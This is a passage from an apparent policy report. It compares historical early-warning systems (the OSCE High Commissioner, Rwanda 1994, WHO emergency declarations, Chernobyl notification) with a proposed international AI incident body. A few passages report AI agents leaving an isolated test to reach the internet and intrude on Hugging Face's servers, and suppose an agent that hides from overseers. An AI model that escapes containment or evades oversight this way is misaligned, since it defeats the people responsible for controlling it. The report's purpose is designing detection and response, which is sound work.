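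OSCE members have had trouble checking facts too. Under the Moscow Mechanism, which covers human rights, ten states acting together can start an investigation of a country without its consent, but they cannot force it to admit the investigators. Yugoslavia refused visas in 1993, and investigators looking into Turkmenistan in 2003 and Belarus in 2011 had to work from other countries. An AI body would be in a similar position if it could investigate a developer but could not get access to its logs.

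### An official with a preventive mandate

In 1992, with Yugoslavia at war, the same states created a High Commissioner on National Minorities to deal with ethnic tensions before they turned violent. According to a history of the post on the OSCE website, some governments feared that the new official would encourage separatists, and others that neighbouring countries would use him to interfere. The states therefore barred him from individual cases and from situations involving organised terrorism, and told him to work in confidence. But the OSCE's *Mandate* confirms that he can get involved without the approval of the other OSCE states or even of the country concerned. No other procedure in the table lets one person start work so early.

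Max van der Stoel, a former Dutch foreign minister, became High Commissioner on National Minorities at the start of 1993, with three advisers, a secretary and a budget of about $400,000. He worked mainly through visits and letters. His *Reflections on the Role of the OSCE High Commissioner on National Minorities* explains that party leaders often make stronger demands in public than in private, so publicity could wreck a compromise. His recommendations were not binding, and he wanted to keep them that way because he thought governments would cooperate less if they felt coerced.

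Van der Stoel went to Macedonia more than 50 times between 1993 and 2001, mostly over the grievances of its Albanian minority, according to Czapliński's *The HCNM's Engagement in Macedonia*. When police shot a man dead in February 1995 while trying to stop classes at an unofficial Albanian university, van der Stoel arrived two days later to calm things down. He then spent five years on the underlying problem, the lack of university teaching in Albanian. In July 2000 parliament passed a law allowing a compromise he had proposed, a new private university teaching in several languages.

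### Two formal warnings

The High Commissioner can also issue a formal early warning, which goes on the agenda of the next meeting of the OSCE's Permanent Council. The threshold is only a "prima facie risk of potential conflict". Dozens of the situations the office has dealt with must have met that threshold, but the OSCE counts just two formal warnings, over Macedonia in 1999 and Kyrgyzstan in 2010.

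Van der Stoel issued the warning over Macedonia on 12 May 1999, when refugees from the war in Kosovo had increased the country's population by more than 10% within a few weeks. The OSCE (1999) reported that he told the Permanent Council this could destabilise the country unless other governments took in refugees faster and gave more money. Western countries eventually flew out more than 70,000 refugees, and Macedonia did not break apart. The warning may have helped, but the relief effort was already under way, and the war ended a month later, after which almost all the refugees went home within weeks.

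The warning over Kyrgyzstan came too late. After a visit in November 2009, Knut Vollebaek, the High Commissioner at the time, wrote in a confidential report that ethnic relations were deteriorating at an alarming pace. In April 2010 an uprising removed the president, and a mob attacked Meskhetian Turks near the capital. Vollebaek visited again and, at his own request, addressed the Permanent Council in person on 6 May. *Early warning — no action?* (Machl, 2010), written by one of his senior advisers, reports that several states thought he had worded his concerns too strongly. Clashes on 19 May killed two people. The main violence, between ethnic Kyrgyz and Uzbeks in the south, began on the night of 10 June. Vollebaek issued the formal warning on the morning of 12 June, when many people were already dying. More than 400 people died within five days, according to the OSCE.

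In response to the formal warning, Kazakhstan, which held the OSCE chair, convened an emergency session two days later. In *Early warning to the (special) Permanent Council on 14 June 2010*, Vollebaek (2010) asked the states to take the matter to the UN Security Council and to support immediate action to restore order. The OSCE did not approve a 52-person police advisory group until 22 July, 40 days after the warning, and was still recruiting its members when Machl wrote. The Security Council had not put Kyrgyzstan on its agenda.

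Vollebaek's speech of 6 May came 35 days before the worst violence. In terms of the inequality D + R < H, detection had worked, but the response used up all the remaining time. Nobody can know whether the states would have reacted better to a formal warning in May, and some already thought the informal one was excessive.

### Why the alarm was so rare

Formal warnings are rare partly because of how the High Commissioners understood them. Machl calls the formal warning a last resort, for when quiet diplomacy has run out of options. Van der Stoel told the *Financial Times* that part of his job was "to take action to avoid early warnings". On this view, issuing a warning means admitting that private persuasion has failed, and it may also destroy the trust needed to continue. The High Commissioner therefore has good reasons to try another visit first, but a warning issued only after all such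 visits have failed is no longer early.

This counts in favour of the High Commissioner's quiet work. He needed no threshold, consensus or meeting to begin, and Czapliński, who was van der Stoel's senior adviser, saw a link between his visits and some changes in Macedonian policy. A low number of alarms is what successful prevention would look like. (It is also what a timid official would produce, so the number alone can't settle the matter.)

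But the rare use of the formal warning is a point against it, because there were too few steps between a confidential letter and a public alarm. The Cold War missile-warning system had routine conferences among duty officers as a middle step. Vollebaek had to improvise one by asking to speak on 6 May. An AI body could require one, such as a confidential briefing from the director whenever a sign passes a low threshold. Members would get used to hearing about risks that came to nothing, and the director would lose less by speaking.

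Another drawback of working in confidence was that donors did not feel much urgency. Van der Stoel had been telling governments since 1993 that relations between the two communities mattered, but by early 2001 pledges for his university fell far short of the €25 million or so it needed. After an Albanian insurgency broke out, he raised more than 90% of the money fairly quickly because, as Czapliński writes, donors began to see why those relations mattered.

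### Rwanda, from the January cable to the Security Council

About 800,000 people died in the Rwandan genocide between April and July 1994. UN peacekeepers under the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire were in the country throughout. An independent inquiry for the UN, led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, reviewed the cables and meeting records and published its findings in 1999.

| 1994 | What officials had heard | What they decided |
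|---|---|---|
| 11 January | An informant's account of militia training, lists of Tutsi and hidden weapons | UN headquarters forbids a raid on the weapons |
| February | Reports of arms distribution, assassinations and target lists | Headquarters lets the peacekeepers only support the Rwandan police |
| 5 April | Security worsening, peace agreement stalled | The Security Council extends the mission by just under four months |
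| 21 April | Thousands of civilians dead, massacres continuing | The Council cuts the force to about 270 |
| 17 May | An estimated 200,000 dead by the end of April | The Council votes to expand the force, to as many as 5,500 |

In his cable of 11 January, Dallaire reported that a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, a militia linked to the ruling party, had told him it had trained 1,700 men. The trainer had orders to register all Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected that this was for their extermination. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes and planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops, the best equipped in the force. He offered to show the UN a cache of at least 135 weapons in exchange for protection for his family.

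Dallaire planned to act on this within 36 hours, although he admitted that it might be a trap. Kofi Annan, then head of UN peacekeeping, replied in cables signed by his deputy, Iqbal Riza. The first told Dallaire to take no action, not even reconnaissance, until he received guidance. The next ruled out the raid because it went beyond the mission's mandate. Instead, Dallaire and the UN's envoy, Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, were to confront Rwanda's president and give him 48 hours to report what he had done about the militia. The president never reported back. They also confronted the head of his party, who reportedly ordered the militia's weapons to be handed out faster.

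The UN's information was incomplete in January. It had one informant, and nobody had checked his story. Inspecting the cache was the obvious way to check it, but Annan's first cable ruled that out. Officials who fear what they would have to do next have a reason not to find out more, so unwillingness to act can keep information incomplete. An AI developer that declines to search its old logs may be doing so for the same reason.

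The warning also reached some officials before others. The UN's two heads of political affairs told the inquiry that they had not seen the cable when it arrived, and the secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said he saw it only later. Yet Dallaire and Booh Booh told the Belgian, French and American ambassadors in Kigali about the militia within two days, so diplomats from two permanent members of the Security Council knew. Annan's instructions included a threat to take the matter to the full Council if violence broke out in the capital. This made the Council's involvement depend on harm having already occurred, although the information pointed to future harm.

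An early Council meeting might not have solved the problem. Its members had already dropped weapons recovery from the mandate that the secretary-general proposed in 1993. Dallaire's request in January was much smaller, since he wanted only permission to use troops he already had. He wouldn't have needed a meeting in New York if his mandate had clearly allowed this.

By February, part of the problem was interpretation. Dallaire and Booh Booh sent increasingly alarming reports and kept asking to seize weapons. But after a wave of killings, Booh Booh wrote on 24 February that he had no conclusive evidence of an ethnic motive, and in early March Dallaire also discounted the idea. Boutros-Ghali concentrated on the stalled peace agreement and tried to put pressure on the parties by threatening to withdraw the peacekeepers unless they made progress. But according to the informant, the militia wanted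 at least the Belgian troops to leave.

The decisions of April had a different cause. The Council's members knew enough and had met repeatedly, but they were unwilling to send soldiers. On 6 April someone shot down the president's plane, and organised killing began within hours. Rwandan soldiers murdered the Belgian peacekeepers guarding the prime minister, and Belgium announced its withdrawal and lobbied for the whole mission to leave, much as the informant had predicted. On 21 April the Council declared itself "appalled" by the deaths of thousands of civilians and voted unanimously to cut the force. Nigeria had earlier proposed strengthening it, but told the other members that it could not support this for lack of political will. Britain argued that reinforcement wasn't feasible, citing the UN's recent experience in Somalia.

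The United Nations (1999) inquiry called the lack of resources and political commitment the fundamental failure. It also listed weak analysis and poor information flow as separate problems, and the January cable is a fair example of both. A better alarm system could have helped in January but would have been useless by 21 April.

Rwanda's government held a seat on the Security Council throughout the genocide. Its representative took part in discussions of massacres by forces on the government's side and voted against the arms embargo of 17 May. An AI body will need developers at its meetings because they have the evidence, but a developer should not vote on a case about its own model.

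### Why people fail to act on warnings

Richard Betts described this pattern long before Rwanda. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that the worst mistakes in the best-known intelligence failures were usually made by the leaders who received the intelligence, rather than the people who collected or analysed it. He doubted that reorganisation would solve this, and concluded that some failures are inevitable because every remedy has drawbacks. Analysts who report more faint signs also raise more false alarms, and when an agency appoints someone to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues soon treat the objections as routine.

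George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, examined why leaders may not respond to a warning. Early on, the evidence is ambiguous and the possible responses have serious drawbacks, so a leader who accepts the warning must face an unpleasant choice that could otherwise wait. They also argue that critics who call something a missed opportunity must show that a workable response existed at the time. The January raid comes closer to meeting this test than most proposals about Rwanda, because Dallaire had a plan and was ready to carry it out. Even so, the raid might have uncovered one cache and left the militia intact.

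*Recasting the Warning–Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) treats warning as an attempt to persuade. Recipients have to notice the message, believe it and rank it above their other business, and whether they do depends heavily on who sends it and how. Dallaire sent his cable to the secretary-general's military adviser under the title "Request for Protection for Informant", which gave little indication that it warned of a possible plan of extermination. In May 2010, Vollebaek's audience noticed his warning but thought it exaggerated. The paper's account explains these two cases better than a lack of political will does, though it doesn't help much to explain the Council's vote of 21 April.

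A strong objection to this line of research is that averted crises leave little trace. Suppose governments receive 100 warnings, half of them about conflicts that would break out if nobody acted. They act on 60, chosen at random, and always succeed. Wars then break out in 20 of the 40 places where they didn't act. A historian who starts from the wars will find 20 ignored warnings and no heeded ones, and may conclude that governments never listen, even though they acted on 60% of the warnings. Officials can't claim 60 successes either, because 30 of those places would have stayed peaceful anyway and nobody can tell which.

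The objection is right that Rwanda, Kyrgyzstan and Ukraine can't show how often warnings fail, and Czapliński concedes that the extent of van der Stoel's success in Macedonia is "virtually impossible to measure". The objection has less force against the detailed record of a single case. The cables show what Annan refused and why, whatever happened elsewhere. An AI body could make its own successes easier to study by recording every alert and its estimated probability on arrival, then adding what the recipients did and how long they took. Researchers could then compare the alerts that people acted on with those they ignored.

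Even Neukirch (2014), writing about the OSCE's own preventive work, calls timely warning important but "by no means sufficient". Timely warning has not been enough for famine agencies either.

### Where AI incidents differ from wars

Much of the pessimism in this literature comes from the sacrifices that acting can require. Stopping a massacre may mean sending soldiers to die in a country that few voters care about. OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion by leaving a test switched off. It would have lost some time and data, which managers do care about, but many AI incidents should need far less political will than Rwanda did. The exception is shutting down a model that millions of people and businesses already depend on, which would be expensive and unpopular.

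Sovereignty is also less of an obstacle for an AI body. Russia could ignore the Vienna Document because no court or police force could make it comply. Most AI developers are companies, and their own governments can fine them, search their offices or order them to stop. A foreign developer, however, can refuse to answer almost as easily as a foreign state.

People who plan a war also react to being watched. When the UN confronted Rwanda's ruling party, it may have sped up the arming of the militia. A software fault does not react, and its developer usually wants to fix it. But someone misusing a model might well act faster or hide, and so might an AI agent that could read its operator's messages, so in those cases a body should consider whom it tells first.

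AI bodies have a harder time getting information than conflict-warning bodies do. Analysts can count tanks in satellite images, and van der Stoel could visit a town and ask people about their neighbours. The early signs of an AI incident are mostly in a company's private logs, where even the staff may overlook them. The history of conflict warning therefore probably makes detection look too easy. It also overstates the time available to respond, since Vollebaek had 35 days between his speech and the killings in Osh, while AI agents can do serious damage within hours.

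## How quickly did disease and nuclear alarm systems act?

In five health emergencies between 2009 and 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO) took between 7 and 138 days to declare an international emergency after it first heard of the outbreak. The Soviet Union took almost three days to admit the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, and a treaty now requires governments to report such accidents immediately. Some of these delays happened because nobody had recognised the danger, and others because officials knew about it but hesitated to say so.

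### How an outbreak becomes an international emergency

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic had shown how long a country could go without reporting an outbreak. According to *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the first SARS cases in China dated from mid-November 2002, but WHO received its first report in February 2003. The old rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, while the new ones cover any event that might threaten health in other countries, including chemical and radiological accidents and unidentified illnesses.

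The current International Health Regulations, reproduced in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), require national officials to be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. If they conclude that the event may be an international emergency, they have another 24 hours to notify WHO through a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any time. Governments can add their own steps. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, for example, the focal point seeks the health ministry's approval before reporting a disease on the always-notify list.

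That list has four entries: smallpox, wild polio, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. A single case is enough. For other events, officials work through four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

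A government must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions, even if nobody knows what the disease is. For example, if several nurses at one hospital die of an unidentified fever, the government should report it before any laboratory has found the cause, because the event is unusual and illness among health staff counts towards a serious impact. Officials can also call an impact serious when there are few or no human cases. If they know too little to answer the questions, they should still consult WHO.

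Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the questions on 175 past events. An investigator answered them using only what people had known at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events that were, but also 80 of the 129 that weren't. That is a reasonable balance when reporting takes little effort. More worryingly, the investigator and the experts agreed on whether an event was serious only about half the time, compared with 96% on travel and trade restrictions. Many proposed triggers for AI incidents also depend on words like "serious" and "significant". The real miss rate is probably higher, since the investigator faced no political pressure against reporting.

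WHO can follow up press reports and other unofficial sources without waiting for a government to notify it, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours of being asked. Most signals go no further than a first check. WHO's regional office for the Americas reports monthly averages of 1,000 relevant signals, 35 new events and five rapid risk assessments (PAHO, 2023).

WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the affected country and convening an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which only advises. The committee can meet by video. The country can present its case but can't ask to postpone the meeting. A declaration allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations, which no country has to follow.

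### Four declarations, from H1N1 to mpox

| Outbreak | WHO first hears of it | Committee first meets | Emergency declared | Days from first report to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
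| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |

H1N1, or swine flu, was the first test of the procedure. The committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency the same day. The virus was a new strain of a subtype that had circulated in people for decades, so it did not clearly belong on the always-notify list. But it was unusual and had already crossed a border, and the Annex 2 questions require notice when both are true.

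In June 2009 Chan also declared a pandemic, using a separate scale for influenza, and governments bought large stocks of vaccine. Most cases turned out to be mild. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money, and critics objected that WHO had kept most committee members' names secret. Later estimates put deaths between 150,000 and 575,000, so it was hardly a false alarm. Most of the criticism was about the June declaration and the vaccine contracts rather than the April meeting, which cost very little.

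By 2014, WHO may have taken that lesson too far and become too reluctant to declare an emergency. It knew about Ebola in Guinea in March, and by June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was saying the epidemic was out of control. Internal emails that journalists later obtained show that WHO officials discussed declaring an emergency in June and worried that it would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. More than 900 people had died by the time Chan declared one, and the epidemic eventually killed over 11,000.

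A review panel found in 2015 that early warnings had not led to an adequate response, according to *Epidemic Failure*. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* partly blames the criteria for giving too little weight to whether a country needs outside help. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had such weak health systems that a modest number of cases overwhelmed them. By the time the case count was alarming on its own, the best chance to help had passed. An AI body could make the same mistake if it considered only how much damage an incident had done and not whether the developer could stop it.

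The WHO's emergency committee on Covid-19 first met after about three weeks, on 22–23 January 2020. Its 15 members were split, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. He declared one on 30 January, when the committee met again and advised him to. *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), written by a committee member, describes both meetings. Between 23 and 30 January, confirmed cases worldwide rose from 581 to 7,818. Some of the rise came from better testing, but the virus was clearly spreading much faster than the committee's timetable allowed for.

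Still, the lost week probably mattered less than the six weeks after it. When WHO declared the emergency, only six countries or territories outside mainland China had reported more than ten cases, according to *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic*, yet much of the world didn't react until WHO used the word "pandemic" in mid-March. Many governments had ignored the emergency declaration, even though it had legal effect under the Regulations and the word "pandemic" did not.

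The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events for WHO in 2021, thought WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January and that most countries had wasted February. It also blamed the Regulations themselves, which it said "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action" (quoted in *Managing pandemics as super wicked problems*). The governments that wrote them built in reasons for caution because they wanted to prevent unnecessary travel and trade restrictions.

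The panel proposed reversing the burden of proof for respiratory disease. *From security to solidarity* explains that officials should treat an outbreak as a potential international emergency unless strong evidence suggests otherwise. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* adds that reviews of both SARS and Covid-19 found the same error of waiting for "sufficient" evidence. This change would produce more false alarms, which is tolerable if the first response causes little disruption, but would be much less so if every alarm led governments to ground flights.

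The mpox declaration showed what happens when the committee and the director-general disagree. In June 2022 the members advised against an emergency by 11 votes to 3. They met again on 21 July, when 9 were against and 6 in favour, and Tedros declared one anyway two days later. Reported cases had grown from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 in the month between his two decisions. He was entitled to overrule the committee, but he had waited for it twice. (The outbreak declined from August onwards, though vaccination and changes in behaviour could explain this without the declaration.)

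### The Ebola emergency of 2026

In May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency before the committee had met, which WHO (2026) calls the first such case. A rare form of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment, had spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to Uganda. Tedros consulted both countries' health ministers before making the declaration. The committee met two days afterwards and agreed with him.

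In the declaration, WHO also acknowledged significant uncertainty about the true number of infections. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists only ten confirmed cases across the two countries, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in one Congolese province. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two apparently unconnected travellers had fallen ill in Uganda's capital, so WHO inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than the count. In 2014, WHO had treated similar uncertainty as a reason to wait.

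Even so, the alarm came late, because the virus had circulated for weeks before anyone identified it. Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026) reported that WHO thought the outbreak had probably started about two months before 20 May. If it began around 20 March, the time divides as follows.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Probable start to WHO's first alert | About 20 March to 5 May | About 46 |
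| Alert to laboratory confirmation | 5 to 15 May | 10 |
| Confirmation to declaration | 15 to 17 May | 2 |
| Declaration to the committee's meeting | 17 to 19 May | 2 |

Tedros saved about two days out of sixty by skipping the committee, whereas a suitable test might have let the laboratory confirm the outbreak 15 days earlier. Field tests on 30 April came back negative because they looked for the type of Ebola virus that usually causes outbreaks in Congo, according to Magome's *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say* (2026). WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) notes that the widely used GeneXpert machine cannot detect Bundibugyo virus.

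Staff also had reason to be suspicious without a test, because four health workers at one hospital died within four days. But other fevers were circulating, and few clinicians suspected Ebola (WHO, 2026). WHO describes a "four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and confirmation, although the dates it gives are less than three weeks apart. The first known patient was probably not the first person infected. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) cites a US estimate that the outbreak began around 1 April and Red Cross reports that workers were exposed in late March.

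By 17 November the Congolese outbreak had reached 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Fighting kept health teams out of many areas, and the epidemic might have grown even larger without the quick declaration, so these figures don't show that the declaration was useless. Detection was still a problem six months on. Of the 720 people who had died in the previous three weeks, 452 had died outside treatment centres.

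### Did committees apply the criteria consistently?

An event legally counts as an emergency if it is extraordinary, poses a risk to other countries through the international spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. The WHO body that applies these tests has not always reached similar answers in similar cases.

The clearest comparison is with an earlier Ebola epidemic in the same part of Congo. In June 2019, after more than 2,000 cases, infected travellers carried the disease into Uganda. WHO's emergency committee agreed that the event was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but advised against declaring an emergency, partly because it thought formal recommendations wouldn't improve the response. WHO declared one the following month. In 2026, a similar crossing into Uganda led WHO to declare an emergency after ten confirmed cases.

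There was good reason to worry more in 2026 than in 2019, when doctors had an effective vaccine. It is sensible to ask whether an alarm will help, but that is a separate question from whether there is an emergency. Because the committee answered both with a single "no", governments could easily mistake a judgement that an alarm would not help for a judgement that the danger was small.

Other comparisons reflect better on WHO. Hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship shortly before the 2026 Ebola declaration. Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) note in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* that the two diseases had similar early death rates but spread differently, which helps explain why WHO declared an emergency only for Ebola. They also list geopolitics among the influences on such decisions.

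*From PHEIC to PHECs* reports that the committees' membership and reasoning have also often been criticized. It also discusses a separate alarm that the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) can raise for the continent. *Dealing with mpox in southeast Asia* notes that Africa CDC raised this alarm for mpox in August 2024, and WHO declared its second mpox emergency a day later. WHO had already called its committee, so the timing doesn't prove that one alarm caused the other. Still, a second body with its own power to raise the alarm makes it harder for the first to delay a decision. National AI institutes could have that power alongside an international AI body.

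### Why a yes-or-no alarm comes late

An official who thinks an outbreak has a 30% chance of becoming a global crisis can't express that with a yes-or-no alarm. Raising the alarm suggests certainty and may bring travel bans on the affected country, while not raising it suggests there is little to worry about. Because the same alarm covers both a serious possibility and a catastrophe in progress, a careful official will wait until the outbreak is close to a catastrophe, which is too late for an early warning.

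Calling a meeting can mislead the public when a body can only declare an emergency or decline to. When the Covid-19 committee's meeting ended without a declaration on 23 January 2020, the public result was that the outbreak was not an international emergency, even though half the experts thought it was. Without a meeting, there would have been no such headline. The director of an AI body might therefore delay a meeting for fear that a "no" would falsely reassure people, unless the body could issue an intermediate alert.

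Tedros and the Covid-19 committee both wanted more than two alert levels, and some people proposed a traffic-light system. According to *To tier or not to tier*, experts had discussed an intermediate alert for nearly a decade, but governments eventually left it out because critics thought it wouldn't fix the underlying weaknesses. The objection has some force, since the notice WHO published about the Wuhan cases on 5 January 2020 was in effect an intermediate alert, and few governments did much about it. Governments might also respond to an intermediate alert with the same travel bans as a full one, or WHO might leave difficult cases at the intermediate level indefinitely.

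An AI body could avoid some of this by attaching a specific duty to its lower alert level, as the Cold War missile-warning system did with its routine conferences. An amber alert for AI might require developers to search their logs for a named pattern within a day and report back, so that they have a defined task beyond judging how worried to be.

### What the 2024 amendments changed

Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024. The changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, but the United States rejected them. The main addition is a new level, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

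The "high risk" wording lets the director-general use the new level before the worst has happened. But the new level is above the existing alarm, so the director-general can use it only for an event that already counts as an international emergency. It may help when governments have heard the alarm and not reacted, as in February 2020, but not when WHO needs a milder warning, as it did on 23 January that year.

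Some smaller changes do favour earlier warning. Officials must now assess clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause using the Annex 2 questions, which partly follows the Independent Panel's advice. If a country refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO "should" now tell other countries what it knows, whereas the earlier wording was "may". The 48-hour and 24-hour deadlines are unchanged. WHO still cannot send investigators without a country's consent, and governments face no penalty for hiding an outbreak.

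Tedros's power to act alone in 2026 predated the amendments. The Regulations already said that if the director-general and the affected country agree there is an emergency, the committee's views are needed only on the recommendations. But another paragraph tells the director-general to consider the committee's advice when deciding whether there is an emergency, which may explain why nobody had used the power before. A founding document for an AI body should state plainly whether its director can raise the alarm before a meeting, because an ambiguous power may go unused for years.

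### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Officials on the site knew within hours that the accident was grave. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on the afternoon of 27 April but told no other country about the accident.

On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. But other Swedish stations were also recording high readings, the mixture of radioactive substances pointed to a damaged reactor, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials initially told Swedish diplomats that they had no information about an accident. At nine that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, Moscow television broadcast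 a short statement admitting that an accident had occurred.

The delay mattered because iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, work best if people take them shortly before exposure or within hours of it. Poland started giving out iodine on 29 April and reached about 18 million people. It could have started two days earlier if anyone had warned it.

Governments agreed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the Chernobyl accident, and it came into force in October 1986. It applies when a release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur" and has crossed, or may cross, a border and could affect another country's radiological safety. If a reactor is losing its cooling and such a release looks likely, the government must give notice even though no radiation has escaped.

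A country reporting a nuclear accident must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The country must then follow up with details such as the probable cause, the weather and the expected behaviour of the release. Each country names a contact point, and the IAEA's must be available around the clock.

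The IAEA immediately passes the notice to its members and any other country that may be affected, and supplies further information on request. It can do this without a committee meeting or anyone declaring an emergency. But the convention gives the IAEA no power to inspect the site or compel a government to answer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, governments asked it to provide its own analysis and forecasts in an emergency, because relaying what Japan reported had not been enough. In an accident, the IAEA still largely relays information, although several proposals for an international AI agency take it as their model.

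The convention also lets the country where an accident happens decide whether it has a duty to report it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident there, and no government reported one or gave an official explanation for the ruthenium. The amounts over Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the plant was responsible.

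### What would correspond to these systems in AI?

| | Disease outbreak | Nuclear accident | AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can measure | Infections, if the test covers the pathogen | Radiation, with standard detectors | Particular acts, such as traffic leaving an isolated test |
| Who else can detect it | Doctors abroad, once travellers fall ill | Any country downwind | Sometimes the victim, often nobody |
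| What an honest report can cost | Travel and trade bans | Food import bans, pressure to close plants | Lawsuits, investigations, bad publicity |

Radiation is the easiest of the three to measure. Detectors in Sweden and Ukraine give readings in the same units, which can be compared without knowing what went wrong at the reactor. AI has no such unit, but a body can come closer to one by choosing triggers that an engineer can check in a log, such as whether a model in an isolated test has reached the internet or used a password that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet from an isolated test weeks before they entered Hugging Face.

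Much AI monitoring has the same weakness as the Ebola tests in Congo. It looks for known kinds of misbehaviour, so a negative result doesn't rule out other kinds. When test results don't fit patients' symptoms, as happened in Bunia on 30 April, someone should send the samples elsewhere for testing. Similarly, a developer should ask a second team to investigate if its monitors find nothing but its servers are behaving oddly.

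AI compares worst on outside detection. Hugging Face is a fairly close parallel to Forsmark, since it found an intruder on its own servers without knowing whose it was. But the Australian government's systems missed a similar intrusion. Radiation crosses borders on its own, whereas a model that misbehaves inside its developer's network may leave no trace anywhere else. Somebody would have to build the AI equivalent of the downwind detector. For example, cloud companies could watch for unauthorised copies of models, and organisations could plant fake passwords that raise an alarm when anyone tries to use them.

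The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident within a day of Forsmark's alarm, after more than two days of silence, which suggests that independent detection does more to prompt disclosure than a legal duty does. The ruthenium case shows that detection isn't always enough, because a government or company can keep denying what others have measured if the harm is small and nobody can inspect the site.

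Countries that report outbreaks honestly can face travel restrictions as a result. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of Covid-19 on 24 November 2021, and within two days several countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, though the variant was already spreading elsewhere. WHO can ask a government to reconsider such restrictions but can't overrule it. In its 2026 Ebola declaration, WHO urged all countries to keep their borders open, arguing that closures push travellers towards unmonitored crossings.

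Nuclear reports can backfire on a smaller scale. When Slovenia's Krško plant leaked coolant in June 2008, the government alerted the rest of the European Union, which caused alarm across the continent although no radiation had escaped. Austria complained that the first message it received had described the event as an exercise. The plant was running again within days, so the harm from over-reporting was limited to brief bad publicity.

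AI developers face a different penalty, which comes more from courts, regulators and customers than from foreign governments. It is easier to reduce because a legislature can decide how prosecutors and plaintiffs may use an incident report. WHO's confidentiality rule is a useful starting point. It generally keeps a country's notification from other governments until a condition in the Regulations is met, such as a declared emergency, confirmed international spread or evidence that the country can't contain the disease. An AI body could make a similar promise to developers, except that it would immediately tell anyone whose systems were at risk.

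## What can be agreed in advance so that action does not wait for a meeting?

Developers and governments can agree in advance on who may stop an AI system, on what evidence and for how long, so that a committee reviews the stop afterwards instead of authorising it. This is necessary because software agents can do damage within minutes, while a committee usually takes hours or days to meet and decide. Such agreements work best when the first step causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

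| Arrangement | How it works | Delay it shortens | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt | Software stops a system when a measurement crosses a limit | Assessment, convening and decision | It misses whatever nobody thought to measure |
| Duty officer with delegated powers | One person on shift may order certain measures alone | Convening | The officer may hesitate |
| Temporary order | A restriction starts at once and lapses unless someone confirms it | Decision | Renewal can become routine |
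| Pre-drafted agreement | Governments settle a text before they need it | Decision | Nobody has to sign it |
| Round-the-clock contact | A named office answers at any hour | Reporting | Whoever answers may have no authority |
| Rehearsal | People practise their response to an invented incident | Decision and action | Players know that it isn't real |

### A halt that took two and a half hours

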